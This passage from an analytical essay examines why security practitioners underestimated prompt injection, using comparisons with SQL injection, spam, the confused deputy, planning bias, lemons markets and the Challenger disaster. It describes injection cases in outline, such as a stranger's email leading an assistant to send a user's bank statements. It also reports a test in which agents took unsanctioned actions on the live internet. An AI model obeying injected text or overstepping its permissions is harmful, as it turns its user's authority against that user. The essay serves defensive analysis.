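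A year later, InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam* found that even some critics thought Gates was making progress. Microsoft had filtering software, a programme called Sender ID, and more than 100,000 Hotmail accounts used only to attract spam for study. After the two years were up, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quoted Scott Chasin of the email security firm MX Logic, who said anybody could tell from their inbox that the prediction had not come true. In January 2009, *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) still called spam a nuisance for companies and consumers. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* reported Microsoft's own figure that spam had reached 97 per cent of all email.

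Some evidence supports Gates, however. Merill (2008), in *Bill Gates was right about spam*, a post on a personal blog, showed a Gmail account whose filter had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days. According to the owner, the filter had missed no spam and blocked nothing by mistake. A filter that missed only one spam message in a thousand would have let about 19 through. This is one person's inbox, and he is unlikely to have checked all 19,326 messages for mistakes, but many people had similar experiences as filters improved.

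People can see less spam even as its share of all email grows. When 60 per cent of email is spam, there are 150 spam messages for every 100 wanted ones, and a filter that misses 1 per cent of spam lets one or two through. At 97 per cent, there are more than 3,200, and the same filter lets 32 through. The two percentages come from different companies, so the comparison is rough, but filters had to become about twenty times better to keep the amount of spam in inboxes the same.

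Gates was wrong about the date for most users and about the method, since filtering accounted for most of the improvement, and charging strangers for email never caught on. He recognized the problem, but his payment scheme was still only an idea, and part of his mistake was assuming it would spread as widely as it needed to in order to be useful. Davidad's forecast that researchers would solve jailbreaks by the end of 2024 is closer to Gates's prediction than to anything in the history of SQL injection, because it also relied on a promising method that determined attackers had not yet tested for long.

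In the same talk, Gates complained about virus writers and wished they "would just do the same stuff they did last year". People who rely on a static test assume that attackers will keep using the same methods.

| Problem | First public description | Dismissal or promised fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 1998 | Microsoft's reported reply in 1998 that it was "not a problem" | Attacks peaked around 2010; a mass theft of data in 2023; official alert in 2024 |
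| Buffer overflows | By 1972 | No documented dismissal | Morris worm in 1988; still "prevalent" in 2025 |
| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | Browser filters from 2009, a partial fix | Microsoft and Google withdrew their filters in 2018 and 2019 |
| Spam | 1978 | Gates in 2004: "solved" within two years | Reached 97 per cent of email by Microsoft's count, but filters hid most of it from many users |

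These four cases can't show how often people dismiss a new vulnerability, because they are famous for having lasted, and flaws that programmers took seriously and fixed within a year rarely get a written history. Even so, the table contains only one reported denial and one confident promise. The common pattern is that a remedy existed but many people didn't use it.

### What the NCSC said about SQL injection

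In 2023, as companies began to build products on language models, security industry writers often explained prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection. In an article for IBM, Poremba (2023) called the two attacks "similar". ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* attributed the comparison to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The NCSC had not made it. In March 2023, *ChatGPT and large language models* said only that language models were prone to "injection attacks". In August, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* mentioned SQL injection as an older attack that specialists understood and that had become much less common. It suggested that testing language model products might need different techniques, closer to social engineering. It also said that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with the technology and that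 nobody had a surefire mitigation. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a companion post published the same day, advised developers to put a system of fixed rules around the model to keep it from taking damaging actions.

Coverage from the time supports this reading. Neither The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* nor the report in Infosecurity Magazine mentions a similarity to SQL injection. ThreatDown seems to have added the comparison, and concluded gloomily that people were still seeing SQL injection 25 years after its discovery. The comparison could therefore make a reader more pessimistic as easily as more hopeful.

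In December 2025, David C called the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous", expanding on a doubt that the agency had already raised. In conversations with other security professionals, he had noticed that many with experience of web applications misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was conceptually like SQL injection. This is one official's impression and he gave no numbers, but it's more direct evidence of what practitioners believe than most surveys have collected.

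He accepted that the two attacks look alike. In both, as in cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, a system treats data as an instruction. But a parameterised query works by enforcing a distinction between commands and data that exists in a database and doesn't exist in a language model. Training a model to favour some text, or marking other text as data, is an attempt to "overlay" that distinction on the model.

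Another difference is that users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in the text it reads, as when Dana wants hers to do what Tom's email asks. A parameterised query can safely treat every supplied value as data, because no honest customer needs a surname to run as a command.

Some of the press made the December post sound gloomier than it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that David C considered training, detection and marking text as data "doomed to failure". He wrote that these methods can't remove the flaw, but he recommended marking data to make attacks harder. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported a warning that breaches would probably exceed those of the SQL injection era. The post's title does say that prompt injection "may be worse", but the post forecast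 that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if developers don't design for the problem.

### The confused deputy

David C proposed replacing the comparison. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting an idea from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988).

Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from about 1977, when he worked with a system at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it should save debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics for Tymshare in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there.

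Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to save the debugging information. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it write there and the billing records were lost.

The compiler acted for both the customer and Tymshare, with some authority from each. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to save the debugging information, but it had no way to specify this to the operating system.

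Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in its own directory, because somebody might have a legitimate reason to save output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and programmers would have to update the list whenever they added another. Tymshare's engineers gave programs a way to specify which authority they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new exception either opened a security hole or broke something that worked.

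Hardy's solution was the capability, which is something like a ticket that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer who wants debugging information gives the compiler a ticket for one of their own files. They can't give it a ticket for the billing file because they don't have one. The compiler has Tymshare's ticket for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. Hardy's company sold an operating system based on capabilities, so he had an interest in the idea, but that doesn't affect the logic.

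Dana's assistant is a deputy too. It has her authority to read her files and send email, and it processes text from people who lack that authority. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to send them Dana's bank statements, it has used her authority for the stranger's purpose. A programmer can fix the compiler by rewriting it to use the right ticket every time, but a model works out whose wishes to follow afresh each time, partly from text that an attacker wrote. This is why David C calls it *inherently* confusable.

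The confused deputy comparison covers more attacks than the one with SQL injection. In Hardy's story, the customer supplied a file name where the compiler expected one, so no command was disguised as data. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code also worked without planted instructions. It got Claude to use the user's authority for an attacker's benefit, which made Claude a confused deputy. The comparison fits jailbreaks less well, because the attacker is the person the assistant is supposed to work for.

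Hardy's remedy also partly works for language models. The model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following, but the software around it can limit its authority. David C recommends a rule from a Twitter exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. When Dana's assistant reads the garden centre's newsletter, it can then do only what the garden centre could do, so it can't open her bank statements even if it confuses the newsletter's instructions with hers.

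According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". If Tom's email asked for a document that Dana can open and Tom can't, the assistant couldn't help, even though Dana had told it to do whatever he asked. She would have to approve the exception herself, and people who approve a lot of requests stop reading them.

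Steve Wilson of OWASP prefers to compare agents to employees. In the December report in Infosecurity Magazine, he said that defending agents was "far more like defending the humans inside an organization" than like securing traditional software, since agents and people can both be manipulated or confused. This comparison leads to much the same advice about monitoring and containment, but it understates one risk. A trick that fools one employee may not fool a colleague, whereas a vendor's customers may all be using the same model, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on one customer's agent can try it on all the others.

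### What SQL injection still teaches

David C is right that a developer who looks for an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models will probably not find one. The history of SQL injection is still a useful guide to partial defences and to how slowly good practice spreads.

Magic quotes stopped some attacks, but websites also came to depend on them without their owners' knowledge. A prompt injection detector that a platform switches on by default could have the same effect. Developers who build on the platform may never see the attacks it blocks, and may give their agents more access than they would without it. If the vendor then weakens the detector because it flags too many harmless messages, those developers have no way of knowing that their products have become less safe. Vendors can avoid some of this by clearly documenting what the detector misses.

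Language model vulnerabilities may be fixed at a quite different pace from SQL injection. SQL injection lasted partly because the flaw was in a vast number of separate programs, and each needed its own programmer to fix it. A few companies run the most widely used language models, so when one of them trains a model to resist injections better, every product that uses the new model benefits, even if its developer has never heard of the attack. In this respect, the history of SQL injection is too pessimistic a guide to language models.

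But better training only lowers the success rate. Containment depends on what each product lets its agent read and do, which its developers have to decide for themselves, as website owners did. Containment is also harder to check. CISA and the FBI note that a simple code review would reveal how common SQL injection flaws are, because the mistake is visible in the program. To check Dana's assistant for prompt injection, a reviewer has to work out what a stranger could make it do with everything it can reach, because there is no faulty line of code to find. The answer changes whenever somebody connects the assistant to another service.

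The breaches that David C fears would repeat an earlier pattern, in which companies connected a technology widely and secured it only after the damage was done. According to The Record, SQL injection attacks led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government more than a decade after Forristal published the remedy. Warnings about prompt injection have come early and from official sources, and some vendors repeat them. Developers have less excuse this time for not knowing about the flaw, but they have no remedy as complete and easy to apply as the one programmers neglected in 1998.

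## What explains the repeated misjudgement?

Programmers who left SQL injection holes in their products often didn't know about the flaw or were in a hurry. Ignorance explains less of the misjudgement about language models, because many of the people who were too optimistic knew the attacks well. Cat Wu led the product she was describing when she said Anthropic had mitigated nearly every attack. Davidad made his forecast after reading a new paper on jailbreaks, and StruQ was designed specifically to stop prompt injection.

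The repeated misjudgement could have psychological, economic or organisational causes, or a combination of them. A rival view is that companies judged the risk correctly and took it because the product was worth it.

### Designers who test their own designs

Schneier wrote in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from a hopeless amateur to an expert, can design a cipher that he doesn't know how to break. The writer Cory Doctorow named the law in 2004 and worded it to cover security systems in general. In 1864 the computing pioneer Charles Babbage had already remarked that everybody who knew a little about deciphering was convinced he could make a cipher nobody else could read.

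Schneier argues that designers rely on weak evidence. They attack their own system, fail to break it and conclude that nobody can. But someone who overlooked a weakness while designing a system will probably overlook it again while testing. One of Schneier's readers quoted an example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised an encryption scheme that he thought even a government couldn't crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

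Successive repairs can make it more tempting to mistake an improved system for a safe one. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day, the second after three days and the third after two weeks, in a rainstorm. The fourth has stood for a month and survived two storms. It is clearly the best of the four, but that doesn't make it safe. The time Davies's team needed to jailbreak a leading model grew in much the same way.

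If Schneier's law is right, outsiders should break defences that passed their designers' tests, even when the designers are experts. The retest of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues fits this well, as do the earlier failures with image classifiers. Schneier later called his law an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. In the original study, people whose scores averaged in the 12th percentile estimated that they were in the 62nd. The effect fits the record less well than the law does, because professional researchers designed most of the defences that failed.

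The usual remedy for a failure of imagination is to let outsiders attack the system. Anthropic had two outside companies test auto mode, and some of its staff still made exaggerated claims about it, so a failure of imagination can't be the whole explanation.

Even designers with excellent imaginations would miss a lot. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) gives a statistical reason. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours, ten thousand times as long, will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson printed 100,000 and 10 per cent, ten times what his own figures imply, but the correct numbers make his argument stronger.)

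Anderson saw two relevant solutions. A single change may remove a large share of the bugs at once, or engineers can make the part that security depends on small enough to check completely. Parameterised queries were such a change for SQL injection. Containment is an attempt at the second solution, because a short program that decides which addresses an agent may contact is far easier to check than a language model.

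### Forecasts based on the plan

People also underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They thought it came from an "internal approach" to prediction, in which planners think through the steps of their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out.

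Working through a plan step by step misleads people because it usually needs many things to go right. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or storms. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Suppose a defence has to hold against ten kinds of attack and has a 95 per cent chance of holding against each. A developer who considers the attacks one by one will feel confident about each, but if the chances are independent, the defence will hold against all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

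Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked for a date that assumed everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that one. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

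The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than the others generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people blamed their past delays on outside events that were unlikely to recur. The optimism disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted somebody else's finishing time overestimated it.

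This explanation fits the forecasts that had a date. Davidad and Bill Gates each based a prediction on one promising method and apparently gave little weight to how earlier methods had fared. The traders who bet on Davidad's question were observers, and they thought a solution very unlikely. But observers in the experiments were too pessimistic, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about outside critics too.

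The comparison with predicting when a thesis will be finished fits less well in other respects. Most of the claims about prompt injection included no deadline, so nobody can measure how late they were. Securing a language model also involves an opponent who can change the task overnight, and unlike a thesis, it may not be possible to finish.

Early practitioners could say that they had nothing to compare their work with. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasting problems are nearly unique, such as predicting when leukaemia will be cured. They suggested that a forecaster who can't compare the costs of different projects might instead compare how far each went over budget. Similarly, the developer of a new defence can ask how much attack success rates usually rise once outsiders design attacks against a defence. Anyone has been able to make that comparison since October 2025, when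 Nasr and colleagues published a retest in which two defences that had stopped every static attack failed against most of the adaptive ones. A developer who knew this would put much less trust in a new test result showing no successful attacks.

### Trust in a model that follows instructions

Working with language models can lead developers to rely on instructions for security, a mistake that other software doesn't encourage. A developer who asks a model for a shorter answer gets one, and after a few hundred experiences like this, it seems natural to ask the model to ignore attacks as well.

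People keep proposing to protect a model by telling it to resist malicious instructions. Riley Goodside tried warning GPT-3 about trick directions in September 2022. Three years later, a reader called Robin, commenting on *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025), asked whether a prompt could simply tell the model not to let any input change its objectives. Robin thought the question was probably naive, but another reader called it "an excellent thought" and pointed out that Google already used something similar in Gemini, as one of several layers of defence.

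Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt injection competition, in 2023, calls such warnings the worst defences of all. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he says that they did not work at all in the competition, but that some companies still offer them as a solution. He also reports that many people he has spoken to expect models to become more resistant to attack as they become more capable. Davies's results suggest that greater capability alone improves resistance only slightly.

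A model's success at refusing harmful requests may also lead people to overestimate how secure agents are. Schulhoff has met people who believe agents are better defended than chatbots, but in his competitions, agents were much easier to attack. He suspects it is easier for a model to learn never to discuss bombs than to learn when to send an email.

Trust in the model is sometimes justified. In Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge, nobody managed to trick his email assistant, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. Willison credits the AI companies' training for results like this, but the challenge didn't include a version without the rules, so it is unknown how much the rules contributed.

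This explanation correctly predicts that newcomers will keep proposing defences that consist only of instructions to the model. But it is hard to distinguish from a simpler explanation, that adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort. A developer may add one without much faith that it will work.

### What buyers cannot see

Sellers have a reason to overstate security if buyers can't check it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described the problem in the used-car market, and Anderson applied the idea to security products.

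Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which and buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market, even if no seller lies. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

Security is hard for a buyer to inspect. Schneier points out in *Security in the Real World* that you can watch an encryption product encrypt and decrypt a file without learning whether the encryption is secure. Similarly, Dana's employer can see that a prompt injection detector lets ordinary email through and blocks a few famous attacks, but a weak detector would do both too.

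Anderson explained how independent evaluation, the obvious answer, can fail. Under the Orange Book scheme, the American government tested products that it was going to rely on itself. Later schemes made vendors pay for the evaluation, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the results satisfactory in none. Anthropic likewise paid for the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode. That doesn't make the result wrong, and Anthropic published several of the test's weaknesses, but a buyer would learn more from a test that the vendor neither commissioned nor paid for.

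Schulhoff describes a typical guardrail sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. The security chief of a large company is worried about prompt injection and calls a vendor. The vendor attacks the company's models with an automated tool, which gets them to produce hate speech and bad advice. It then offers a guardrail that it claims catches almost everything, and the company signs a large contract. The buyer learns very little from the attack, because such tools succeed against every model, and the claim about the guardrail usually comes from a static test.

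Schulhoff has a financial interest too. His company sells courses on AI security and private red-teaming, and his post advises readers to hire or train an expert and then advertises the next course. His criticism would steer money away from guardrail vendors and partly towards people like him. But his main evidence, the retest of 12 defences he carried out with researchers from several AI companies, doesn't depend on his word. He has also been too pessimistic about a defence. His post described an attack that was supposed to defeat CaMeL, but in February 2026 he added a note that the attack doesn't work.

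Ismail Pelaseyed, a co-founder of the guardrail vendor Superagent, partly agrees with Schulhoff. Superagent's blog had argued that builders could now meaningfully defend their agents. In *AI Guardrails Are Useless*, Pelaseyed (2026) calls most guardrails on the market "security theater", but he defends the idea behind them and blames products that are generic, static and unrelated to what a particular agent does. That conclusion suits Superagent, which has its own product to sell. But Schulhoff also allows that a very specific guardrail may be useful, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. Neither gives test results for a guardrail built around one company's agent.

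The theory of lemons assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. In an interview on Lenny's Podcast, *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, Schulhoff said that vendors who claim to catch everything are telling "a complete lie", which implies that they know the claim is false. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, disagrees with Anderson and argues that neither the buyer nor the seller of security knows enough to make a rational decision.

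There is a little evidence for and against the idea that sellers know their defences are weak. Schulhoff says that people who work in AI security told him privately that they doubted many of the products, and complained of misleading tests and tests done only in English. Those people sound like Akerlof's car sellers, though Schulhoff doesn't say how many there were. But researchers who publish a defence are inviting others to break it, which they would be unlikely to do if they knew it was weak. Schneier's law explains how a seller can sincerely believe in a defence that doesn't work.

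Buyers may not learn much from experience either. A 2010 Forrester study commissioned by Microsoft and RSA found that nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Grigg discusses the study in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) and admits that it doesn't settle the argument with Anderson, because it covers only what buyers know.

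One objection to the comparison with cars is that copies of a detector are all the same, so one good public test could inform every buyer. Every used car is different, which is why the buyer knows so little, as a message quoted by Leichter (2007) in *interesting paper on the economics of security* points out. The retest of 12 defences provided such a test for a few named products. If the market is the main problem, public tests should push vendors to improve their detectors or lower their claims. If sellers and buyers both still believe in the products after such tests, the psychological explanations are probably more important.

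Commercial incentives explain bold advertising better than they explain researchers' misjudgements. They fit the pattern at Anthropic, where engineers wrote cautiously in technical posts while colleagues made bolder claims on stage and on Twitter. But such incentives don't explain why Davidad, who had no jailbreak defence to sell, also underestimated the problem.

### A flaw that everyone has got used to

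In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had seen gas erode O-rings on earlier flights, even though the design didn't allow for any erosion. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA kept flying, and called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a small departure from what should happen until it no longer seems like a departure.

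Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to see damage to the shuttle as routine. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage was so regular that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added a heat-resistant putty, which appeared to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

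Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring flaw and that the question was how they defined the risk. Senior reviewers could have stopped the flights, but they relied on information from the project teams, who had already decided the damage was acceptable. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it. Foam had also been coming off for years, and a few days after the accident the programme's manager held up a piece of it and said, "We were comfortable with it."

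In December 2025 Johann Rehberger applied the idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that vendors treat the unreliable output of language models as if it were reliable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or stop having people check. Rehberger thinks they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

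A year without a successful attack should reassure a company more when more attackers are trying. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that its agent is secure. If one in ten vulnerable agents is successfully attacked each year, a year without a successful attack should raise the company's confidence from 50 to about 53 per cent. If nine in ten are, the same experience should raise it to about 91 per cent.

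People who study these attacks mostly think the first case is closer to the truth. In the same interview, Schulhoff's host quoted Alex Komoroske as saying that the only reason there had been no massive attack was that adoption was still early. The summary of the December 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* attributed the lack of harm to luck. Low adoption was a better explanation in 2025 than it is now, after another year of growth in the use of agents. If serious losses remain rare as adoption increases, the defences may account for more of the lack of harm.

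Vaughan's theory predicts that people will become less careful the longer they go without a disaster. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did become less careful as a session went on, although some of that was surely boredom. But OpenAI has grown more cautious about prompt injection since 2023, even though there has been no public catastrophe. The theory also can't explain the fixes of September 2022, because people proposed them within days of learning about the attack, before they had time to get used to the flaw.

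The comparison with NASA is also inexact because many companies had no stricter practice to abandon. NASA had a standard, that O-rings shouldn't erode, and gradually stopped applying it. These companies released agents that were vulnerable from the first day. The theory fits their customers better, especially those who began by checking every action an agent took and later stopped.

Willison has predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. He was right to give a date, because without one he could treat every quiet month as part of the build-up, and nothing could count against the theory.

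### Two professions and a closed report

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a system by its average score, so they see a rise from 90 to 99 per cent as a major success. Security specialists look for the one attack that gets through. As a result, a machine-learning team may think its work is nearly finished when attackers can still get through, and a security team may treat a weakness of the whole model as an ordinary bug.

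Schulhoff says that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." By his account, someone who fixes a bug in a program can be almost certain that it is gone, whereas someone who tries to fix one in a model can be almost certain that it isn't. This is too strong as a general rule, since training has made many attacks rarer, but it explains why the ordinary process of reproducing a reported attack, fixing it and closing the report can mislead. Schulhoff gives the example of a prompt injection that researchers reported in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The company said it had patched the flaw, but the flaw was still there, and it remained after the researchers reported it again and Perplexity patched it a second time.

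A company can also fix a reported attack without fixing the wider weakness behind it. In August 2026 Willison described how researchers had recovered the hidden reasoning of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by jailbreaking weaker models from the same companies. All three companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer carry out the attack. But this doesn't show that the weaker models have become any harder to jailbreak.

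Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, could add to the misunderstanding. Each programme covers only certain kinds of flaw, and a company has good reason to exclude attacks that consist only of clever wording. Automated tools can find thousands of these attacks in any model, and paying for every one would be very expensive without telling the engineers what to change. But a manager who counts open reports would see none of the excluded attacks, and could conclude from a low count that the product is secure.

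The documented cases show that the scope of disclosure policies matters, but they don't show a uniform policy. AI Now's attack on Claude Code and Codex fell outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, even though it ran a harmful program on the user's computer. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on auto mode as "Informative". But Anthropic doesn't exclude jailbreaks from all its programs. It offered rewards for attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and it invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne.

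Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had defined it as serious. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hides the problem without anyone intending it to. The published cases don't show what managers at AI companies were told about the attacks that their policies excluded, so we can't tell from them whether the same thing has happened there.

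Hiring from the other profession won't fix this by itself, because a company needs both people who know that the model can be fooled and people who know how to limit the damage, working on the same product. Schulhoff recommends AI researchers over traditional security staff, but he also says that most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from lapses in ordinary security, such as running untrusted code without a sandbox. David C noticed that experienced web security specialists misunderstood prompt injection because they expected it to behave like SQL injection.

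### The case that companies accepted the risk

Perhaps the companies weren't mistaken. Anderson described a common attitude in the software business as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He called this perfectly rational in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because the first company to attract many users may keep them for years. Strong security can even deter the outside developers a platform needs, since it makes their work harder.

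Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing an agent six months early is worth $50 million to its maker but carries a one in ten chance of an attack that costs $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company should release the agent even though it knows the defence is imperfect, and its engineers might have estimated the danger correctly.

Schulhoff says that attacks on the model are no concern in 99 per cent of deployments, because a chatbot with no access to private data or tools can do little damage. He gives no data for that figure, but if it is even roughly right, many companies that ignore prompt injection have made a sensible decision, whether or not they understand the subject.

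In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Willison pointed out that the remaining 11 per cent would still get through. Anthropic accepted that risk openly by publishing the figure and making auto mode the default, and it has a good argument that the alternative was worse.

People accept a risk more easily when somebody else will suffer the loss. Anderson compared countries with different rules about disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. If customers would bear $90 million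 of the $100 million loss in the invented example, the company's own expected loss falls to $1 million. It will then release the agent much more readily, which may be right for its shareholders but wrong for nearly everyone else.

Accepting a risk can also be hard to separate from misjudging it, because a company that doesn't pay for its failures has less reason to find out how likely they are. The British banks had little reason to worry about fraud, and Anderson writes that epidemics of it eventually "demolished their complacency".

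People can also be surprised by the results of a risk they chose to take. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which knows these systems well, tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations.

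Schneier took a harsher view in August 2025, writing that most people developing these technologies were "just pretending" that prompt injection wasn't there. He inferred this from companies continuing to release vulnerable agents, but companies would also do that if they had honestly misjudged the risk or openly decided to accept it.

Accepted risk is a good explanation for much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have done since 2025, when both said publicly that their defences would sometimes fail. It doesn't explain why Wu made a stronger claim. Nor does it explain why academics published attack success rates near zero that soon proved far too low, since nobody gains by accepting the risk that a published result is wrong.

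### Telling an error from a gamble

The people who investigated Challenger faced the same question. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, Vaughan found from the documents that the disaster resulted from a mistake, and that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly risked lives. This contradicted the usual story that managers under pressure had knowingly overruled their engineers and risked the crew's lives.

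She notes that NASA stopped flights to repair other problems that it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. An agency willing to risk its crews' lives to keep to a schedule would have been tempted to fly with the crack too, so the decision to stop suggests that NASA sincerely thought the O-rings were less dangerous.

Similar evidence could separate error from accepted risk at an AI company.

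| Evidence | If the company misjudged the problem | If it accepted the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its private estimate of how often attacks would succeed | Far lower than the rate outsiders achieved | Close to that rate |
| Its precautions before release | Few, because it expected the defence to hold | Limits on the agent, monitoring and money set aside for losses |
| Its reaction to a successful attack | It changes its plans or withdraws a claim | It follows a response it had already prepared |
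| How its own staff use the product | On machines with valuable files and passwords | In a sandbox |
| A new law that makes it pay for customers' losses | Little change until it sees convincing attacks | Quick tightening, with no new technical evidence |

Some of this evidence already exists for auto mode. Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that almost everyone at Anthropic used it. People who thought it was weak would probably be more careful with their own work, so this suggests that the confidence was sincere. The evidence would be stronger if Wu and Shihipar had also said whether their colleagues ran it in a sandbox. Anthropic's reply to Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed suggests otherwise, because the company had already written in May that auto mode was no substitute for a sandbox. People at the company may have held different views.

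Promising to cover losses from prompt injection would be a good test of whether an AI company believes in its own defences, because the company would lose money if they failed. Tony H., a reader of Schneier's blog, joked about a bank that claims a perfect defence against fraudsters but won't refund customers whose money they steal. An AI company's refusal to make such a promise would prove less, because a cautious lawyer might advise against the promise however good the defences were.

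The private estimates in the table's first row would be the best evidence, but only if they date from before the attack, because after a break-in people can say that no defence is perfect whether or not they expected it. Vaughan could reconstruct what NASA's engineers had believed because the agency documented its flight reviews and official investigators published much of the record. AI companies keep most of their equivalent records private.

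## Is it fair to say that practitioners underestimate the problem?

Without those records, outsiders judge practitioners largely by what they say in public. Much of what they have said since 2022 was pessimistic, and a lot of it was right. A defender could argue that the charge of underestimation rests on a few memorable blunders and ignores both the people who warned early and the progress since.

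### Early warnings

Within a week of naming prompt injection, Willison doubted that anyone knew how to stop it. In February 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Among other dangers, they warned of injections that copy themselves from system to system, which is how the Copilot for Word flaw that Willison described in 2026 worked. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2023 list of language model risks, and Britain's NCSC suggested the same year that the flaw might be inherent in the technology.

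So the charge can't be true of practitioners in general. But OWASP's ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ranks risks by how serious they are, and a serious flaw may be easy to fix. Injection flaws, including SQL injection, stayed at the top of OWASP's older ranking for websites for years after programmers had a complete remedy. A company could have agreed in 2023 that prompt injection was the biggest risk and still expected the next year's model to eliminate it. Willison and the NCSC wrote about how hard the problem is to fix, so their warnings are stronger evidence.

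The warnings also make later optimism harder to excuse, because anyone who promised a fix in 2024 could have read reasons to doubt it that were published over the previous two years.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security. Fogel said that practitioners had long known about prompt injection, but that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them". If he is right, many companies know about the risk and have accepted it.

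### Which claims people remember

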